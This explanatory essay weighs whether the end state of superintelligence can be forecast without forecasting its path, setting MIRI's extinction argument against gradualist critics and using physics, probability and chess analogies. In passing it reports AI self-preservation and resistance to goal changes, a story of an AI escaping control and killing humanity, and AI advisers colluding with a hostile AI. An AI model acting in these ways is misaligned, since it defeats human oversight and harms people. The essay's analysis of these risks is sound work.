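# Can we predict where advanced AI ends up without predicting how it gets there?

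## What is claimed about endpoints and paths, and by whom?

Superintelligence usually means AI that would be much better than any human at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet, though the leading AI companies say they are trying. The best-known pessimists about what happens if they succeed work at or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares think that building superintelligence with today's methods will kill everyone on Earth.

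They hold this view with great confidence, but say they cannot tell when superintelligence will arrive, which abilities machines will acquire first, or what next year's systems will be able to do. Their supporters consider these positions consistent, because people can often predict how a process will end without being able to predict the steps in between. Critics, among them the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Matthew Barnett, think the theory has produced few successful forecasts, and they doubt that it deserves much trust on a prediction that nobody can check before the event.

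### Hard calls and easy calls

The fullest statement of the position is Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose introduction is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". They call a question about the future a hard call if nobody can answer it reliably, and an easy call if someone with the right knowledge can, sometimes despite complete ignorance about the details.

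Their first example is a lottery ticket. Nobody can predict which numbers the buyer will choose or which will be drawn, yet "all that uncertainty adds up to a very strong prediction" that the ticket will lose. Lincoln Quirk's review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes this passage. Their second example is an ice cube in a glass of hot water.

We can confidently predict that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn, because we know beforehand that nearly every possible draw makes it lose. If the draw is fair and one of ten million combinations wins, the ticket loses with probability 1 − 1/10,000,000. To reason the same way about superintelligence, a forecaster needs a comparable reason to think that nearly all the ways of building it end in the same place. Yudkowsky and Soares believe they have one, and much of the disagreement with their critics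 is about whether they do.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who agrees with most of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the book's central passages in *Book review if anyone builds it everyone dies*. The book argues that it is relatively easy to notice that the laws of physics permit something and predict that someone will eventually do it, but much harder to predict when. Its authors claim no special gift for answering hard questions, but they think that what happens to everyone if somebody builds superintelligence anytime soon can, "with enough background knowledge and careful reasoning, be an easy call". They later write, "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints."

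Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found twelve examples. Some are historical, such as a prediction from the standpoint of 1975 that future chess programs will not throw away their queens. Others are about what happens after superintelligence, including that it will not dutifully serve the people who made it and that it will repurpose the Earth and leave no survivors. One of the twelve failed. Anybody in 1972 would have predicted that Vesna Vulović would die in her plane crash, but she survived, and the book's last chapter cites her as a reason for hope. The examples that time has already tested concern ability or plain chance. Those about what a superintelligence would choose to do are still untested, and the book's argument depends mostly on them. Quirk finds the distinction between hard and easy calls useful but makes the related complaint that the comparison with physics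 hints at a confidence close to that of natural law.

### Endpoint, trajectory and timing

This section distinguishes three things a forecast can be about. The endpoint is the state in which a process settles, here the situation after superintelligent AI exists. The trajectory, or path, is the sequence of intermediate states on the way there. Timing is the set of dates for that sequence. It is strictly part of the trajectory, but it is useful to treat it separately because a forecaster can know the order of events without the dates, or have a rough date without knowing the order.

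Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite illustration concerns timing. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, they cite Leo Szilard, the physicist who first correctly predicted nuclear chain reactions. When he warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he knew that the technology was possible and that it would matter, but he could not have said that the first weapon would be ready for testing in six years.

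They support this with the record of Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts. In 2021 its users expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later the estimate was 2037, and a year after that it was 2033. These revisions are decent evidence that the forecasters were wrong about dates, but weaker evidence that dates are unknowable, because both moved the estimate earlier and a careful forecaster can correct for a consistent bias.

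MIRI also gives a rough range for timing. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject published shortly before the book, MIRI writes that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades off. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, Soares and Yudkowsky write that nothing in principle prevents a breakthrough tomorrow, and that the threshold might equally be a decade away.

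They commit themselves least on the path itself. Part II of the book is a story about an AI that escapes control and exterminates humanity, and on the website, in *Resources for Part II*, they write that it "isn't a prediction". They reason that each turn in such a story may be plausible alone, but the probabilities multiply. A story with ten turns, each 80 per cent likely, has a probability of about 11 per cent (0.8 to the tenth power). They think the outcome is more likely than any one story because many different stories lead to it.

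Such an outcome is called an attractor, a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points. The opposite is path dependence, where the final state depends on what happens along the way. If AI development is path dependent in the respects that matter for human survival, nobody can predict where it ends up without predicting how it gets there.

### Two views of the road

On the discontinuity view, AI crosses a sharp threshold to decisive power, and people can learn little about what comes after it from what they observe before it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill humanity or to resist having its goals changed, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Whatever keeps it from trying therefore has to work the first time. Their argument does not strictly require AI to advance quickly. They compare AIs to captive dragons,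 which will roast their keepers once grown, whether they grew up quickly or slowly.

This view affects how much we can learn about superintelligence from today's chatbots. The likelihood ratio, a standard measure of how strongly an observation favors one theory over another, is the observation's probability under the first theory divided by its probability under the second. If a friendly chatbot is about as probable on the theory that superintelligence will be lethal as on the theory that it will be safe, the ratio is close to one and the chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence either way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue roughly this, calling today's language models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers trained them repeatedly until they produced friendly answers.

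On the gradualist view, AI's abilities and effects grow through many intermediate stages that resemble and inform later ones. Christiano expects progress to be relatively smooth, and to become smoother as more money and talent flow into the field. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, describe a long continuum between agents with no power and agents that could easily take over the world. Their example from the middle is Microsoft, which nobody could simply switch off but which could not wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to spend time in that middle region too, where people can observe and correct faults. The three men run Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work, and they open by noting that critics say their work endangers the world.

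Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI and posts in his own name, has described how this difference shaped a long debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano. He summarizes Yudkowsky's position as "The journey is a lot harder to predict than the destination" and illustrates it with the prediction that humans would one day send a probe to the Moon. Yudkowsky expects progress to get choppier as superintelligence approaches but claims no secret insight into what will happen from one year to the next.

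Yudkowsky proposed that Christiano write out a batch of concrete predictions implied by smooth progress, and offered to bet against the batch as a whole without naming an alternative future. Someone who thinks the path is unpredictable can reasonably expect a sufficiently detailed set of forecasts to do badly, but can say much less about which ones will fail.

### What MIRI forecasts and what it leaves open

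The positive forecast is that superintelligence is reachable and will be lethal if anyone builds it with present methods. The claim that it is reachable rests on the argument that nothing stops machines at the human level. *The Problem*, by MIRI's staff, points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that within a year, Go AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

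The list of things left open is longer:

- **Dates.** Beyond the loose ranges above, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the arrival of dangerous AI as a hard call.
- **The order of abilities.** Bensinger does not claim that MIRI foresaw machines mastering language years before they could match the best mathematicians or scientists.
- **The winning design.** Bensinger thinks it likely that the first world-endangering AI will need more computing power to train than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, but he is not certain, and he thinks nobody can reasonably estimate how much more.
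- **What a given model will do.** He is generally pessimistic about predicting which system will first show a particular new ability.
- **The means of defeat.** How a superintelligence would beat humanity in a conflict is, in the book's own terms, a hard call, although the authors regard its victory as a very easy one.

Bensinger writes that "MIRI mostly just didn't make predictions about the exact path ML would take" (ML is machine learning, the family of techniques behind current AI). He counts one prediction it did make as falsified. Before neural networks took over the field, MIRI's researchers thought that adding computing power without deep new insight into intelligence was less likely to lead to advanced AI. He also grants that OpenAI's GPT series surprised the MIRI of 2017 more than many other paths would have.

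He does not regard the silence as a failing. He argues that if his colleagues already had little confidence in their picture of the near future, they should have expected to be surprised often without knowing where, and they had little reason to publish guesses they did not believe. He adds that he would like to hear more predictions from anyone else with an excellent record of guessing what successive models could do.

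Around 2016 and 2017, various people at MIRI moved to a median arrival date for advanced AI somewhere between 2030 and 2040, and Bensinger reports that they have shifted only a little since. So the overall pace of progress has not shocked them, even though they did not foresee the form it took.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

People who say the endpoint is predictable may be making either of two claims. The weak endpoint claim is that superintelligence is possible and someone will build it. The strong endpoint claim is that humanity will die if anyone builds it with present methods.

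Yudkowsky and Soares assert both, and they state the second without hedging. It applies to any company or group anywhere, and "everyone" means every person on Earth. MIRI's research leadership has put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response. Both that estimate and the book's claim are conditional, leaving room for governments to stop the technology or for researchers to find better methods, although Yudkowsky has at times sounded as if he expected neither. Jakub Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy in April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke.

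Several steps separate the two claims. A superintelligence would have to be able to defeat humanity, and it would have to end up with goals that give it a reason to. For the second step, MIRI relies partly on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Quirk agrees that artificial minds will greatly exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but he is less persuaded that it would certainly decide to. Mowshowitz accepts nearly all of the argument but concludes that everyone *probably* dies. Both hold a weaker version of the book's forecast but share its main practical conclusion, that nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions.

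Barnett agrees that superintelligence is physically possible, that people will one day develop it, and that they should be careful when they do. He also agrees that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict than what comes before them. But he rejects the inference from these claims that, unless the world pauses AI development, the probability of doom this century is above 80 per cent. His own estimate is below 20 per cent.

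The book's rule about technology, that people eventually do what physics permits, is a good reason to believe the weak claim. But physics also permits a superintelligence that leaves humanity alive, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny, so the rule alone does not favour the strong claim. That claim needs a separate argument about what a superintelligence would want.

Gradualists reply that a theory definite enough to forecast everyone's death should also predict something observable before the endpoint. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares have offered no such predictions that anyone could test on existing systems, and they call such a theory "functionally unfalsifiable". They think its forecast of the endpoint deserves little trust.

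## In physics, when is the end of a process easier to predict than the middle?

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that anyone can check with school physics. In a passage that Quirk quotes, they say that when an ice cube is dropped into hot water, nobody could work out where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but the cube will almost certainly melt. They add that half of physics is like this, and that "we know where almost all paths lead."

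Physicists and chemists have several reasons to trust forecasts of how a process ends that don't predict the middle. They have also studied processes where the same reasoning gives a wrong answer or none.

### Equilibrium

A system is in equilibrium when nothing in it changes on a scale an observer can see. Suppose someone puts 20 grams of ice at 0°C into 250 grams of water at 80°C, in a cup that lets no heat in or out. Melting a gram of ice takes 334 joules, and warming a gram of water by one degree takes 4.186 joules, according to *11.3 Phase Change and Latent Heat*, a chapter of an OpenStax physics textbook.

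Melting the whole cube therefore takes 20 × 334 = 6,680 joules. The water would give up 250 × 4.186 × 80 = 83,720 joules if it cooled all the way to 0°C, which is more than twelve times as much as the ice needs. So the cube melts, and the remaining 77,040 joules set the temperature of the combined 270 grams of water:

77,040 / (270 × 4.186) ≈ 68°C

If the same cube goes into 100 grams of water at 5°C, the water can give up only 100 × 4.186 × 5 = 2,093 joules before it reaches 0°C, enough to melt about 6 of the 20 grams. The process ends with nearly 14 grams of ice floating in water at 0°C. The water would have to start at about 16°C or warmer to melt all the ice.

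The outcome for the hot glass is easy to predict partly because the margin is so wide. If the thermometer read ten degrees too high, the final temperature would be about nine degrees lower than predicted, but the ice would still melt. With 100 grams of water at 16°C, we would need a much better thermometer to predict whether the ice melts. Neither calculation gives the melting time, which depends on the shape of the cube and on whether anyone stirs.

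These predictions also depend on the cup being insulated. Without insulation, the room would slowly warm the cold glass until all its ice melted, and the hot glass would cool, so both would end at room temperature. The states we calculated above count as endpoints only before much heat has leaked through the cup.

Physicists explain why the molecules' individual movements make no difference by counting the ways the molecules can be arranged. The molecules in a glass of water can be arranged in an enormous number of ways that look the same from outside. Entropy measures this number on a logarithmic scale: S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. In the hot glass, entropy rises by about 7.4 joules per kelvin from when the ice goes in to when the temperature evens out. Dividing this rise by k and undoing the logarithm shows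 that the settled state has roughly 10^(2 × 10²³) times as many arrangements as the starting state.

The molecules move at random, with nothing steering them towards the melted state, but almost every arrangement open to them is a melted one. Melted arrangements outnumber unmelted ones by far more than losing combinations outnumber the winning one in the lottery from the book's introduction, where the ratio is perhaps ten million to one.

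Chemical reactions settle in a similar way. At a fixed temperature and pressure, a mixture tends towards the state with the lowest free energy, a quantity that combines energy and entropy. If substance A can turn into B and back, and B's free energy is 20 kilojoules per mole lower (a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules), then at 25°C the mixture settles at exp(20,000 / (8.314 × 298)), or about 3,200, molecules of B for each molecule of A.

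A flask of pure A and a flask of pure B both end with this same mixture. A catalyst speeds up the reaction without changing the final ratio. Chemists can often calculate such a ratio from published tables, even when the intermediate molecules break up too fast to isolate.

### Accumulated chance

Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay. If its half-life is one minute, it has a 50% chance of decaying in the next minute. If it survives, it has the same chance in the minute after that, because atoms do not age. The probability that it survives for t minutes is 2⁻ᵗ.

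A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has a 90 per cent chance of decaying between about 4 seconds and about 4 minutes and 20 seconds from now, so even a good forecast of when it will decay has to cover a nearly sixtyfold range. But the probability that it survives an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. We can make this forecast for a single atom because it has a one-in-two chance of decaying in each minute it survives. The forecast doesn't depend on thermal equilibrium or on averaging the movements of many molecules.

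A survival probability that small is reliable only if the half-life used to calculate it is correct. If one label in a thousand in a laboratory is wrong, and the wrongly labelled atoms are stable, then an atom from its shelves has about a one in a thousand chance of surviving the hour. Anybody who quotes a tiny probability from a formula should ask how likely it is that the formula applies, because the chance that it doesn't is often far larger than the probability it gives.

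The forecast also fails if the chance of decay falls too quickly over time. Suppose an event has a one in two chance of happening in the first minute, one in four in the second, one in eight in the third, and so on. The probability that it never happens is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29 per cent. If the chance in each minute is independent and below one, the event is certain to happen eventually only if the sum of the chances grows without limit, and here the sum is one.

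Quirk ends his review by saying that people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything within decades were right about the danger but wrong about humanity's ability to avoid it. Eighty years without such a war only partly supports this. It is good evidence against the gloomiest forecasts, but we can't tell from it whether people made the world safer or were fairly lucky. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5 per cent every year, the world would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of getting through eighty years without one. At a steady 1 per cent a year, it would have had a 45 per cent chance.

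### Feasibility and motive

Technology forecasts usually combine an argument that something is possible with an argument that somebody will want to do it. Bensinger's Moon probe is a good example.

The main argument that such a probe was possible comes from the rocket equation, which the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903. If a rocket expels its exhaust at speed vₑ, and burning fuel reduces its mass from m₀ to m₁, its own speed increases by

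Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

A rocket needs about 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth, and air resistance and the time spent climbing against gravity raise the requirement to around 13. Kerosene burning in liquid oxygen produces exhaust at about 3 kilometres per second. The rocket must therefore start with e^(13/3), or about 76, times the mass it finishes with. Nearly 99 per cent of its starting mass would have to be fuel, and nobody knows how to build tanks and engines light enough to fit within the rest.

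However, a rocket can drop its empty tanks on the way. If three stages each supply a third of the speed, each stage needs a mass ratio of only about 4.2, which means burning 76 per cent of the mass it starts with. If a stage's tanks and engines weigh one ninth as much as its fuel, about 15 per cent of the starting mass is left for everything above it. After three stages the payload is 0.15³, or about 0.3 per cent, of the launch mass, so a 300-tonne rocket could send roughly a tonne to the Moon.

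Someone who did these sums decades in advance could reasonably conclude that a Moon probe was possible with ordinary fuels and good engineering. The Soviet probe Luna 2 hit the Moon in September 1959, 56 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper. Nobody could have worked out that date from the equation. Luna 2's rocket was a modified missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead, which nobody had thought of in 1903. To get the date right, a forecaster would have needed to foresee the bomb and the Cold War.

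The argument for human flight was even simpler. Around 1500, Leonardo da Vinci studied birds and drew machines with flapping wings. Birds are heavier than air and they fly, so no law of nature prevents a heavier-than-air machine from flying. He was right about this, but his design was wrong. The aeroplane that the Wright brothers flew in 1903 had fixed wings and engine-driven propellers.

Before that flight, the New York Times also reasoned from birds, but reached a very different conclusion. It supposed that evolution might need a thousand years to turn a bird with rudimentary wings into a good flier, and guessed that engineers and mathematicians might need one to ten million years to build a working machine. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the article and notes that the Wrights flew two months and eight days later. Wilbur Wright himself had predicted, two years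 before the article appeared, that people would not fly for a thousand years. Although birds were good evidence that flight was possible, they were a poor guide to how long people would take to achieve it.

Having several routes to the same goal makes success more likely. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, gives the example of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which pursued several approaches in parallel because each approach looked difficult and only one had to work. If five independent routes each have a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. This figure depends on the routes being independent. If all five need the same missing material, or the same government's money, they may all fail together.

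Computing has many more cases of people who foresaw a product but not its date. Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that forecasters are often right that something is possible and that people will want it, but much less often right about when. People foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, more than half a century before screens and chips were good enough for it. Investors in Pets.com correctly believed that Americans would buy pet food online, but lost almost everything. Chewy later built a business worth billions on the same idea.

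Most of these examples are ideas that succeeded, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a feasible and attractive idea fails. A list of predictions made in advance is a better test. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reports that judges rated about 45 per cent of these forecasts as accurate, including direct satellite broadcasts to homes. It warns that the score is hard to judge without a baseline, such as a poll of experts from the time. Because the forecasts had a deadline of 2000, the misses include innovations that arrived late as well as any that never will.

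### Why diamonds last

Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, but graphite is more stable at everyday pressures. Mary Anne White, a chemist at Dalhousie University, led a team that confirmed this, partly by burning diamond powder in oxygen and measuring the heat. The university's *A text‑book altering discovery* (2020) reports that without applied pressure, graphite is more stable at every temperature below 127°C.

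Thermodynamics favours the change of diamond into graphite. *Thermodynamic and Kinetic Tests for Low-Pressure Metal-Flux Growth of Diamond* (Ruoff, 2026) gives the difference in free energy as 3.17 ± 0.15 kilojoules per mole, using figures from White's group. A forecaster who reasoned only from equilibrium would therefore expect every diamond to turn into graphite, but nobody will ever see that happen at room temperature.

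Before diamond's carbon atoms can rearrange into graphite, they have to break strong bonds, which takes energy they very rarely have at room temperature. *Carbon Nanostructures, Nanolayers, and Their Composites* describes diamond as metastable, meaning that a more stable form exists but a high energy barrier keeps diamond from changing into it. *Diamond-to-graphite transformation under hypersonic impact* (2026) cites barriers of about 728 and 1,159 kilojoules per mole for two faces of the crystal. Both are hundreds of times larger than the difference in free energy between diamond and graphite.

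A barrier affects speed exponentially. *Photochemical Hazes in Exoplanetary Skies with Diamonds* (2024), which models whether tiny diamonds could form in the atmospheres of distant planets, uses a rate law fitted to laboratory measurements of diamond turning into graphite. Each of its two terms has the form

speed = G × exp(−E / RT)

where E is the barrier, T the temperature in kelvins, and G and R are constants. One term has a low barrier and dominates at lower temperatures, and the other has a high barrier and takes over when the diamond is very hot. At 2,300 K, or about 2,000°C, the law implies that a millimetre of diamond turns into graphite in about seven hours. At 300 K, a warm room, it implies roughly 10²⁹ years, which is some 10¹⁹ times the age of the universe.

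The room-temperature figure comes from applying the law far outside the conditions in which anyone has measured it, so even its order of magnitude is doubtful. But it uses the lower of the two barriers, about 188 kilojoules per mole. With either of the crystal-face barriers and the same constants, the wait would be much longer.

The size of the diamond matters as well as the temperature. According to *Thermal Conductivity of Diamond Composites*, an ordinary single crystal starts to turn into graphite in a vacuum only above about 1,900°C, while very small diamond particles start at about 900°C. A forecaster who knew only which form of carbon was more stable could not have predicted this difference.

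Diamond can form even where graphite is more stable. In 2024 Ruoff's team grew diamonds at about 1,025°C and normal atmospheric pressure, in a liquid alloy of gallium, iron, nickel and silicon, with methane supplying carbon. Ruoff calculates that large diamonds can grow in such a melt near that temperature only if the effective concentration of carbon is about twice the level at which graphite begins to form. Above that concentration, free energy favours the growth of both diamond and graphite, so it cannot explain why diamond appeared. Ruoff says the experiments do not yet establish why the diamond survived either. He treats the direction of a change, the barrier to it, its speed and the material left at the end as separate things to measure.

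The reverse also happens, at least in simulations. *Metastability and Ostwald Step Rule in the Crystallisation of Diamond and Graphite* (2025) describes simulations in which molten carbon froze into graphite at pressures of up to 15 gigapascals, about 7 gigapascals above the point where diamond becomes the more stable form. Ostwald's step rule explains how this can happen. A liquid often freezes first into whichever solid has the lower barrier to forming, typically the one whose structure is closer to the liquid's.

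The graphite in these simulations then stayed graphite. But the simulations cover very short times, and some of the graphite might have turned into diamond given longer. According to the paper, graphite has turned directly into diamond in experiments at 12.5 gigapascals and above 3,000 K. Within the simulated period, though, the carbon's final form depended on how it froze as well as on the pressure, which makes this a physical case of path dependence.

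### Early draws from an urn

A process can also settle reliably even though no one can predict where it will settle. The standard example is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times.

The share of red balls swings widely at first and then settles down. Mathematicians can prove that it always approaches some fixed value, but that value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent.

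Three draws are enough to see why. The probability of red, red, blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The probability of red, blue, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, also 1/12, as is the probability of blue, red, red. So the probability of exactly two reds is 3/12, or one in four. The probability of three reds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, also one in four, and by symmetry the same is true of one red and of none. In general, after n draws, each of the n + 1 possible numbers of reds is equally likely.

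The earliest draws matter most. If the first ball is red, red has a 75 per cent chance of ending up in the majority. If 750 of the first 1,000 draws are red, the final share will almost certainly lie within a few percentage points of 75 per cent. Watching the middle of this process therefore lets us predict its end quite well, which we could not do from the rules and the starting point alone.

The share of reds becomes predictable if the person puts the drawn ball back and adds nothing. Each draw then has an even chance of being red, and about 95 per cent of the time, between 47 and 53 per cent of 1,000 draws will be red. An early run of reds has no effect on later draws, whereas in Pólya's version it makes further reds more likely. To judge whether early accidents will affect where a process ends up, we can ask which of these two urns it resembles more.

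### Things that nobody built

A forecast based on what is physically possible can fail because people never choose to build it. In 1950 Leo Szilard, whose early warning about nuclear weapons Yudkowsky and Soares admire, described a hydrogen bomb that would spread radioactive cobalt. He thought it could be made large enough to kill everyone on Earth. The physics was plausible, but as far as the public record shows, no country has ever built one, and countries have little reason to want a weapon that would also kill their own people.

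Project Orion had more support. From 1958, American engineers worked on a spacecraft propelled by a series of small nuclear explosions, and they flew a model that used chemical explosives. A treaty banned nuclear explosions in space in 1963, and the project closed in 1965 for political and financial reasons. Nobody knows whether the full-sized ship would have worked.

Somebody who believes that people eventually do whatever physics permits can fairly reply that there is still time for someone to finish the project. Whether someone will then depends on how the chance adds up over time. If every decade brings at least some fixed chance that someone will finish, someone eventually will, but if treaties, costs or fading interest keep shrinking that chance, it may never happen. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to stop the development of more advanced AI, so their own plan relies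 on people being able to leave a feasible thing unbuilt.

### What an endpoint forecast needs

These successes and failures suggest four conditions under which we can forecast an endpoint with confidence while knowing little about the path:

- We know the dynamics of the process, meaning its rules and the important numbers in them.
- It has one attractor, so that every starting point and every accident we cannot rule out leads to the same end.
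- No lasting barrier holds it somewhere else on the way.
- It has enough time to get there before the date the forecast is about.

Whether a process meets the condition about attractors depends on what we already know and how precisely we describe the end. A process with several possible ends is still predictable if we can tell which one it is heading for, as we can with the two glasses of ice by measuring temperature and mass. With Pólya's urn, we can predict that the mix of colours will settle, but not what percentage will be red.

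Whether a barrier prevents a change depends on how much time is allowed. A diamond will probably turn into graphite within 10²⁹ years, but knowing that doesn't help us predict whether it will still be a diamond next century.

We can put a rough number on how much confidence the conditions support. Call the probabilities that each of them fails a, b, c and d. If the forecast comes true whenever all four hold, the probability that it comes true is at least

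1 − (a + b + c + d)

If four conditions together are enough to make a forecast come true, its probability is at least 100 per cent minus the sum of the doubts about each condition, even if the failures are related. With a 5 per cent doubt about each condition, the probability is at least 80 per cent. To guarantee at least 99 per cent, the four doubts must add up to no more than 1 per cent. The actual probability may be higher than this minimum, because the forecast could also come true for reasons the forecaster did not think of.

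For ice in hot water, all four doubts are very small, because people have measured the relevant quantities many times and watched many ice cubes melt. Nobody has yet watched AI development run to its end, and whether it meets the four conditions is an open question. The two sides disagree most about whether it has a single attractor.

Quirk thinks the book's comparison with physics hints at a smug confidence that will grate on readers who do not already agree. In the book's defence, the ice cube does show that people can know the end of a process without knowing the path, which is the main purpose of the comparison. But the near-certainty about the ice cube comes from measurements of ice and water, so it does not carry over to a forecast about AI. Quirk guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares are very sure of their conclusion, though not quite as sure as the comparison suggests.

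## Can you predict that a stronger player wins without predicting its moves?

A chess player picks each move in order to win, and Yudkowsky thinks this kind of steering gives us a way to predict how a process will end without knowing the steps in between. This differs from predicting that ice will melt in a glass of water, because nothing steers the water molecules towards melting the ice.

### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

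In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines watching Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, play a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. He can only guess that each will play the best move Yudkowsky himself can find, so in any given position he would make the same guess for both. He therefore asks what he expects to see when he believes that Kasparov is the better player.

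He expects the game to end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov. An enormous number of positions do, and he can't predict which one will come up. But the belief still has content, because a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against it. The stronger he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on a Kasparov win.

In his second example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction he has no idea whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight. If the trip has ten junctions with three ways out of each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of turns. Yet he confidently predicts that they will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city.

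Most predictions start from a known state. An astronomer, for example, calculates where the planets will be from where they are now. Sometimes we can skip the steps in between. If a coin starts heads up and turns over every minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes, and we can use the same rule to work out what it shows after 37. Yudkowsky, by contrast, can use his model of his friend to predict their destination but none of the turns, and he doesn't have to know where they set out from. He does have to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

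An ice cube predictably melts because nearly every arrangement of its molecules is a melted one. The drive to the airport is nearly the opposite case, because very few of the 59,049 sequences of turns end there, and a driver who turned at random would almost certainly miss it. The passenger's forecast therefore depends entirely on what he knows about the driver. If he is wrong about where his friend is heading, he has no reason to expect to arrive at the airport.

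One reader of the essay commented that this isn't strange, because every control system works the same way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on. This seems right, and it means that the pattern can occur without much intelligence, as long as something keeps correcting its course towards a target we know.

### Why the result can be clearer than the moves

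Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in 2025, with a computer in Kasparov's place. On their book's website, in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they consider a match against Stockfish 17, one of the strongest chess programs. They would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but they can easily predict that it will win.

We expect Stockfish to beat us in nearly every game, but a footnote points out that our guesses about its individual moves don't lead to that prediction. Suppose we wrote down our best guess at the probability of each move Stockfish might make, then simulated a game by drawing its moves from those guesses. The simulated Stockfish would play about as badly as we do and lose about half its games against us. This is puzzling because the moves determine the result, so it seems that our beliefs about the moves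 should determine our beliefs about the result.

A combination lock shows how both beliefs can be reasonable. Suppose your friend knows the three-digit code and you don't. You give each digit a one in ten chance of being the one she dials in each position. If she dialled at random, the lock would open one time in a thousand. But you are nearly certain that she will open it, because you are unsure what she will dial only because you don't know the code, and she will dial the code whatever it is.

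Yudkowsky and Soares explain the chess case similarly. The rules of chess determine which moves are good, but nobody can work out all the consequences of the rules, and Stockfish has worked out more of them than we have. When Stockfish makes a move that looks odd to us, we should mostly conclude that the move is better than it looks. They draw a parallel with AI, saying that the smarter AIs are, the harder it is to predict their actions and the easier it is to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

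### How confident a rating lets us be

Chess players can put numbers on this kind of confidence. The rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised predicts a player's average score from the difference in ratings alone:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and E is the player's expected score per game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings should each score 0.5. A player rated 400 points higher than the opponent should score 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and one rated 800 points higher should score 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

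An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it isn't quite the probability of winning. A player could average 0.91 over 100 games with 91 wins and 9 losses, or with 82 wins and 18 draws. But the formula still lets us predict a player's average score without knowing anything about openings, tactics or either player's next move.

Two players' ratings are enough to forecast a chess game because everything else the forecast needs is already known. Both players want to win, and their past games show how good they are at it. The rules don't change, so skill in last year's games still counts in this year's. There are exactly two sides, and the rules define which positions are wins. If any of these conditions is missing, we can no longer predict the result from the ratings.

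### Barnett's questions

Barnett doesn't think the Stockfish example is a good reason to believe that doom is highly predictable. He thinks the example is badly underspecified and looks much weaker once somebody fills in the details.

He asks why creating a superintelligence would mean playing a zero-sum game against it. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so predicting that Kasparov will win is the same as predicting that Mr. G will lose. Yudkowsky's own airport example isn't zero-sum, because the friend's skill as a driver gets the passenger to his flight. We can infer from somebody's skill that they will get what they want, whether they are an ally or an opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that people and a superintelligence would both have uses for the same land, energy and matter, so they would be rivals at least over those. How much would be left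 for people would then depend on how much the superintelligence wanted, which we can't infer from chess.

Barnett also asks why the contest would have only two players, with all of humanity on one side and all the AIs on the other. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, object similarly that people, unlike chess players, can use every tool they have, including AI. They divide AI systems into those with short-term goals, such as writing a program that somebody can check, and those that plan their own strategies over years. They think the relevant contest is between people with short-term AI helpers and AIs with long-term plans.

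Barak and Edelman doubt that the long-term planners would have much of an advantage, because the world is chaotic and beyond some horizon even a very clever planner predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb. They cite the Swedish army's entrance tests, in which future heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and future doctors about 1.2. This is decent evidence that leading a company takes more than raw intelligence. But everyone tested was human, so the scores are weak evidence about a mind far more intelligent than ours. The argument about helpers also depends on the helpers being on the humans' side, and an AI adviser might instead share the goals of the AI it is supposed to guard against.

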